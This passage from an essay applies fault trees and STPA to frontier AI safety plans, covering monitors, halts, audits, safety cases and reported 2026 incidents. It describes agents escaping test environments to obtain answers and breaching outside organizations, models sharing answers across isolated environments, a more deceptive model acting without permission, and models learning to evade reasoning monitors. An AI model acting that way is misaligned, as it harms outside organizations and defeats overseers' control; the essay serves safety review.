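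Suppose half of the harmful acts that the monitor flags finish before the procedure does, and the probability of H is still 0.05 for the rest. The probability that nobody stops the act is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.57, and the total rises from 0.00087 to 0.0034. If the company shortened the procedure so that only one flagged act in 20 finished first, the total would fall to 0.0011.

This finding matters less if training, tests, audit and monitoring all rely on the same grader. Adding T to the tree then raises the total only from 0.0209 to 0.0234, so the company should deal with the grader first. An STPA table would list both problems without showing which was more urgent.

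Nuclear engineers already combine fault trees with STPA. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* describes how to build a fault tree for a reactor's digital control system, use STPA to find unsafe commands from its software, and add those commands to the tree. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) uses this method and adds events for common causes, such as a software flaw that affects several redundant parts.

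But a tree can include a delay, an omission or a decision only after someone has thought of it, which is where Leveson's objection is strongest. An analyst who keeps asking why a halt might be late could find the 30-minute rule without STPA. STPA makes this depend less on luck by checking every command for four kinds of problem, and these checks also find hazards that lead to other losses, such as the unwarranted halt.

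Some findings also lose information when they become basic events. The analyst has to replace gradual drift with a threshold, such as "the monitor misses more than a fifth of staged harmful acts". The tree has no loops, so it can't show how each round of AI-written code affects the next.

No one yet knows how much more STPA finds in AI systems than fault trees do. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues drew a fault tree of the system they studied, and Barrett and colleagues say they did not compare their framework with others. A fair test would be to give two teams the same system description, have each team use one of the methods, and compare what they find. Until someone does this, it is sensible to use STPA to look for events and a fault tree to work out which combinations of them are enough to cause harm.

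### The limits of STPA

Different analysts can get different results from the same material because, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, people have to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who is a controller. For example, Mylius's table includes a shutdown that lasts too long, while Carlucci and colleagues' table has no entry under duration for the command to stop a copy of the agent. Neither table includes a restart that comes too soon. The four kinds of unsafe action help analysts look for cases but don't guarantee that they will think of every one.

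STPA also doesn't rank its findings by probability. *RL-STPA* describes it as a worst-case method, so an unlikely hazard can appear next to a common one. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because the data they would need aren't public, and invented estimates would have looked more reliable than they were. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most to the people concerned. That narrows the work, but a company still wouldn't know which of two causes of the same loss to fix first.

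The lists can also be long. Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions, and then about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios were too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure, so the team grouped them into a few dozen general types.

Tetteh and colleagues regard cost as the main obstacle to wider use of the method. Mylius is more optimistic and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and one of the people who wrote Google's account also cowrote the STPA Handbook.

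Language models could reduce the labor involved. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate their 250 scenarios and another copy to group them. They checked the scenarios themselves but warn that using the model may have skewed which ones they considered.

Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and compared models from five companies on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with one model to 183 with another, although the tool made every model consider all four kinds of unsafe action for each command. Most of the models gave similar numbers when the researchers repeated the analysis. But the count doesn't show whether a longer list contains more real hazards or only more repetition.

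Without strict instructions, such tools may also cite safety standards that don't exist or propose requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules against these faults and tried them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

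Another result did not replicate. An early run suggested that the tool found every hazard in a set from its own design only when it had the fullest instructions. When the researchers reran the test with less randomness, the tool found more of them with no instructions.

A company that uses language models for STPA should therefore have people check the models' lists of hazards and look for missing ones. Running a second model may add hazards, but agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the list is complete, because they may share blind spots, as Kohli's nine judges did.

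## Reviewing a finished tree and keeping it current

The person who has to judge a fault tree is often not the one who drew it. A board member or a regulator may receive a finished diagram and have to decide how far to trust it. Software can check the algebra, but it can't tell whether the tree leaves out a route to harm or rests on an assumption that nobody has tested. A reviewer can look for such problems by asking six questions:

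1. Is the top event the harm that matters?
2. Has the analyst argued for each gate?
3. What evidence supports each claim that safeguards fail independently?
4. Which cut sets are shortest?
5. Who owns each basic event?
6. What observation would change the tree?

Reviewing the tree in this order saves work. If the top event is wrong, the reviewer can send the tree back without studying the gates. The cut sets mean little until the reviewer has confirmed the gates and the independence claims.

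### Putting the questions to the example plan

Before opening the tree, the reviewer writes down a few outcomes that the company badly wants to avoid, then checks whether the top event would occur in each. Suppose one outcome is that the model breaks into another company's computers during testing. The example plan's top event excludes harm during testing, so the reviewer should ask which other tree covers the break-in.

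Each gate needs a one-sentence argument and evidence to support it. For the gate between the tests and the audit, the argument is that the company audits every model and holds a model back if either check goes badly. The reviewer should ask for the written rule and for an example of the company following it to its own disadvantage.

A reviewer can't tell from separate success rates whether two checks fail independently, so the reviewer also needs counts of joint failures. Suppose researchers plant harmful aims in 100 models, and the tests miss 20 of them while the audit misses 30. If the failures are independent, about six models should get past both checks. If 15 do, the audit has missed 15 of the 20 models that passed the tests, or 75%. The value of I should then be 0.75 instead of 0.3, which raises the total from 0.00087 to 0.0022.

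If nobody has run such a trial, the reviewer can still ask what capabilities a model would need to defeat each safeguard. In Anthropic's sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model, the developers can't rule out that the model could deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. A model that can do one of these may well be able to do the other, so treating the two failures as independent would be too optimistic.

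It helps to read the shortest cut sets aloud as sentences. {G, I} becomes "the grader accepts the harmful behaviour, and the audit doesn't find the aims", which people who work with the grader can judge without knowing algebra. If the shortest set has four members, the reviewer should try to shorten it, starting with the list of things that safeguards may share.

The owner of an event is the person who would notice if it became more likely and has the power to respond. For M this might be the head of the monitoring team, and for H the manager who can order a halt. The reviewer can write the owners' names beside each cut set. If one person owns every event in a set, pressure on that person could weaken all of those safeguards at once, so the tree needs a shared event to represent that pressure.

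Finally, the analyst should say in advance what result would change the tree. For example, the analyst could commit to revising the figure of 0.1 for M if the monitor misses ten or more of 50 staged harmful acts. The chance of that many misses is about 2.5% if M is 0.1, and about 96% if M has risen to 0.3. An analyst who can't name any such result for an event probably has little evidence for the probability assigned to it.

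### What the tree adds to a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The tree shows which combinations of failed claims would defeat that argument.

Path sets and cut sets connect the two. Every claim in the case, such as "the tests reveal harmful aims", has a basic event that would make it false. For the example plan as first drawn, the argument succeeds if the company can establish that training works, that the tests work, that the audit works, or that monitoring and the halt both work. Each of these four routes is a minimal path set. A minimal cut set is a group of claims that blocks all four routes if every claim in it is false, and from which no claim can be removed without leaving a route open. Since the company can't be certain of any claim, its case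 should argue for several routes.

A claim can also be true but poorly supported. For example, the audit might find harmful aims, but the company has never tried it on a flawed model. If several claims have little evidence, the company can use the tree to decide which to test first, starting with those in the shortest cut sets.

Some safety cases rest on a single argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that the systems of that time were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. For more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue that their safeguards worked or that the systems would not use their capabilities to cause such harm. An argument from inability may need no other safeguards while it holds, but it is then a single point of failure, and the whole case fails once a new model has the capability.

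A set of claims that outside evaluators are about to test shows how the tree can help. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
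- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend partly on the claim about detectability, so the four claims provide less assurance than four independent layers would. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. On this reading, two failures could be enough to defeat the argument: training did reward subversion, and the reasoning behind it can't be detected. Apollo's reports will list questions it could not assess, and a reviewer should treat each one as an unsupported claim.

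### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

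According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines have three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

To draw a tree, a reviewer has to know whether the three are substitutes or the plan needs them all. The guidelines treat alignment training as the first line of defence, which implies that the other two can catch what it misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says more explicitly, about the company's protections in general, that if one layer fails, others help to prevent harm, limit its consequences or raise an alert so that people can intervene.

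This mostly describes substitutes, with one exception. Monitoring needs a pause to go with it, as the coding assistant's alarm needed a cut-off. For a top event such as "a model in training gets into an outside organization's systems", the descriptions suggest this tree:

```
Top = misaligned act · escape · (missed alert + late pause)
```

Limiting the consequences doesn't appear, because it would not prevent this top event. It would matter in a tree whose top event included a damage threshold.

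In the same post, OpenAI writes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. This warning is about how likely a sandbox is to fail, not about which gate to use. A sandbox that worked would be enough without monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't trust a sandbox to work.

The tree also needs different figures for training and for later use, because the balance between the safeguards changes. OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. Suppose that in training the probability of a misaligned act is 0.5, the probability of escape is 0.05, and the probability that monitoring fails is 0.1, which gives a combined probability of 0.0025. If the company then gives the model open access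 to the internet, "escape" is certain. With the same monitoring, the probability of a misaligned act would have to fall to 0.025 to keep the combined probability the same.

The monitoring also needs a closer look. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system with several stages, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. If the later stages look only at what the earlier ones pass on, a harmful act gets through when *any* stage misses it, so the stages belong under an OR gate even though they resemble layers of defence. With three stages that each miss one in ten of the harmful acts that reach it, the system misses 27%. Because the later stages reduce false alarms, the company can make the classifiers very sensitive, and a reviewer should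 ask how many harmful acts the classifiers miss.

OpenAI's procedures specify more clearly than many plans who can stop a run. Under the August procedure, its safety, security and research teams all received the most serious alerts and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the September guidelines, the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so an unanswered alert would no longer cause a late pause.

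The guidelines also give several senior managers a veto over each run, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If these three were as accurate and independent as the three reviewers who each missed one problem in ten, they would all miss a serious flaw one time in 1,000. But they all read the same safety case. If it omits the flaw 5% of the time, and nobody can object to a flaw they haven't read about, all three would miss it about 51 times in 1,000.

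thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. Technical staff may also know things that the document leaves out. The guidelines provide for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, and these could serve the same purpose.

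### Testing a tree against the breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown bug while trying to obtain the answers. The same month, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic's models had breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

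A tree drawn beforehand might have left out the event "the test environment reaches real systems". The example plan's tree does not include it, and treats testing only as a safeguard that might miss something. Other risk assessments have had similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so a tree drawn to that scope would probably have left out a model under test. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), noted that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

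With a different top event, the missing branch is easy to find:

```
A model under test gets into an outsider's systems
AND
├── The model attacks something outside the test
├── The model can reach it
│   OR
│   ├── A configuration mistake leaves a way out
│   └── The model breaks out through a flaw
└── Nobody stops the model in time
```

Anthropic's cases belong under the configuration mistake, and the July breach belongs under the flaw. An analyst who asked for the immediate causes of "the model can reach it" could have listed both causes without knowing any technical details. So choosing the top event was the hard part, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

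The tree also shows why alignment training may give little protection in such tests. A model told to attack every machine it can reach can attack a real one without having harmful aims. The event at the top left is then close to certain, so a way out and a slow response are enough to cause the failure.

A box labelled "monitoring" would not have been reliable in July either. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all runs that used tools. A reviewer has to ask both how well a safeguard works and whether it covers the activity in the tree.

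OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that monitoring and a pause would have prevented the breach. The replay is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI ran the test itself, already knew what had happened, and used a recording, so the agents could not react to the monitor.

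A second escape came in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its containment but while it was still introducing the new controls. A model in training got online through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had written in August that compromising one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give a model unauthorized access to the internet. That claim was about compromised software, so it may have been true even though a single configuration mistake could still let a model get online. This time the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

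A shared resource can weaken containment in less obvious ways. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes models that used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers across training environments that should have been isolated. A tree with a separate event for each environment would have treated their failures as independent, although every environment had access to the repository.

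A similar question arises across companies when one outside firm sets up tests for several developers. Suppose three developers each face a 5% chance that a mistake in a test environment exposes real systems.

| | At least one developer exposed | All three exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms with independent mistakes | 14% | 0.0125% |
| One firm that uses the same setup for all three | 5% | 5% |

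Each developer's own risk is 5% either way, so its own tree doesn't change. The shared firm is a common cause only in a tree whose top event involves several developers, which is the kind a regulator might draw. If one client of the firm discloses a breach, the others should check their own test environments at once.

### When to redraw the tree

Each new model generation needs a new review, because the figures in a tree apply to one version of the model and may be worse for the next. According to thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Reusing the older model's figures would have led to an underestimate of the risk.

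New capabilities can matter even before release. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, rather than only during training and evaluations.

The analyst should also redraw the tree when a safeguard takes on a second purpose. For example, a developer might monitor a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. If the developer also starts rewarding or penalizing that reasoning in training, the model may learn to evade the monitor, as models did with the fixed probe. The September guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.

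Developers may also use a model for new purposes, such as grading its successor or generating its successor's training data. Under the guidelines, they should be able to trace all such uses if the model turns out to be misaligned. Through these uses, a flaw in version 1 can become event G in the tree for version 2.

Near misses are a third reason to update the tree. In a fault tree, a near miss is an incident in which all but one of the events in some minimal cut set occurred. In September, a model acted outside its limits and reached the internet, and only the response prevented a possible breach. The analyst should raise the figures for the events that occurred, unless the company has fixed their causes, and add any events that the tree lacked.

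Smaller incidents count as well. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That makes sense for a tree, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model's aims. Failures in ordinary use can also expose gaps in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured, then built new tests from them. In the example plan, such a failure would be a reason to raise B.

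A measured decline in a safeguard should prompt an update to the tree before any incident occurs. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to meet monitorability criteria before their models pass a first capability limit.

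Such a decline can affect the tests as well as the monitor. Suppose the example company reads the model's reasoning in both, and let V be the event that the reasoning no longer reveals harmful aims. V belongs beside both B and M in the tree, like a blind grader that doesn't cause harmful aims, and the smallest cut set becomes {A, I, V}. If V has a probability of 0.1, the total rises from 0.00087 to 0.0038. An analyst who only raised the probability of M would miss the effect on the tests.

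When the company changes a safeguard in response to one of these triggers, the tree needs to include the new safeguard. After the September escape, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that a model needs the system's permission to respond, and that all requests are blocked if Control Room itself fails. A crash would therefore cause an unwarranted halt, which belongs in another tree, rather than a late pause. A new possible cause of a late pause is a model running outside Control Room, and OpenAI continually checks for such models.

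A fixed review date is a useful backstop, since a gradual loss of independence may not set off any of these triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. Six months would be too long without such triggers, because OpenAI paused training twice within three months in 2026, and a tree drawn before the first pause would have been out of date by the second.
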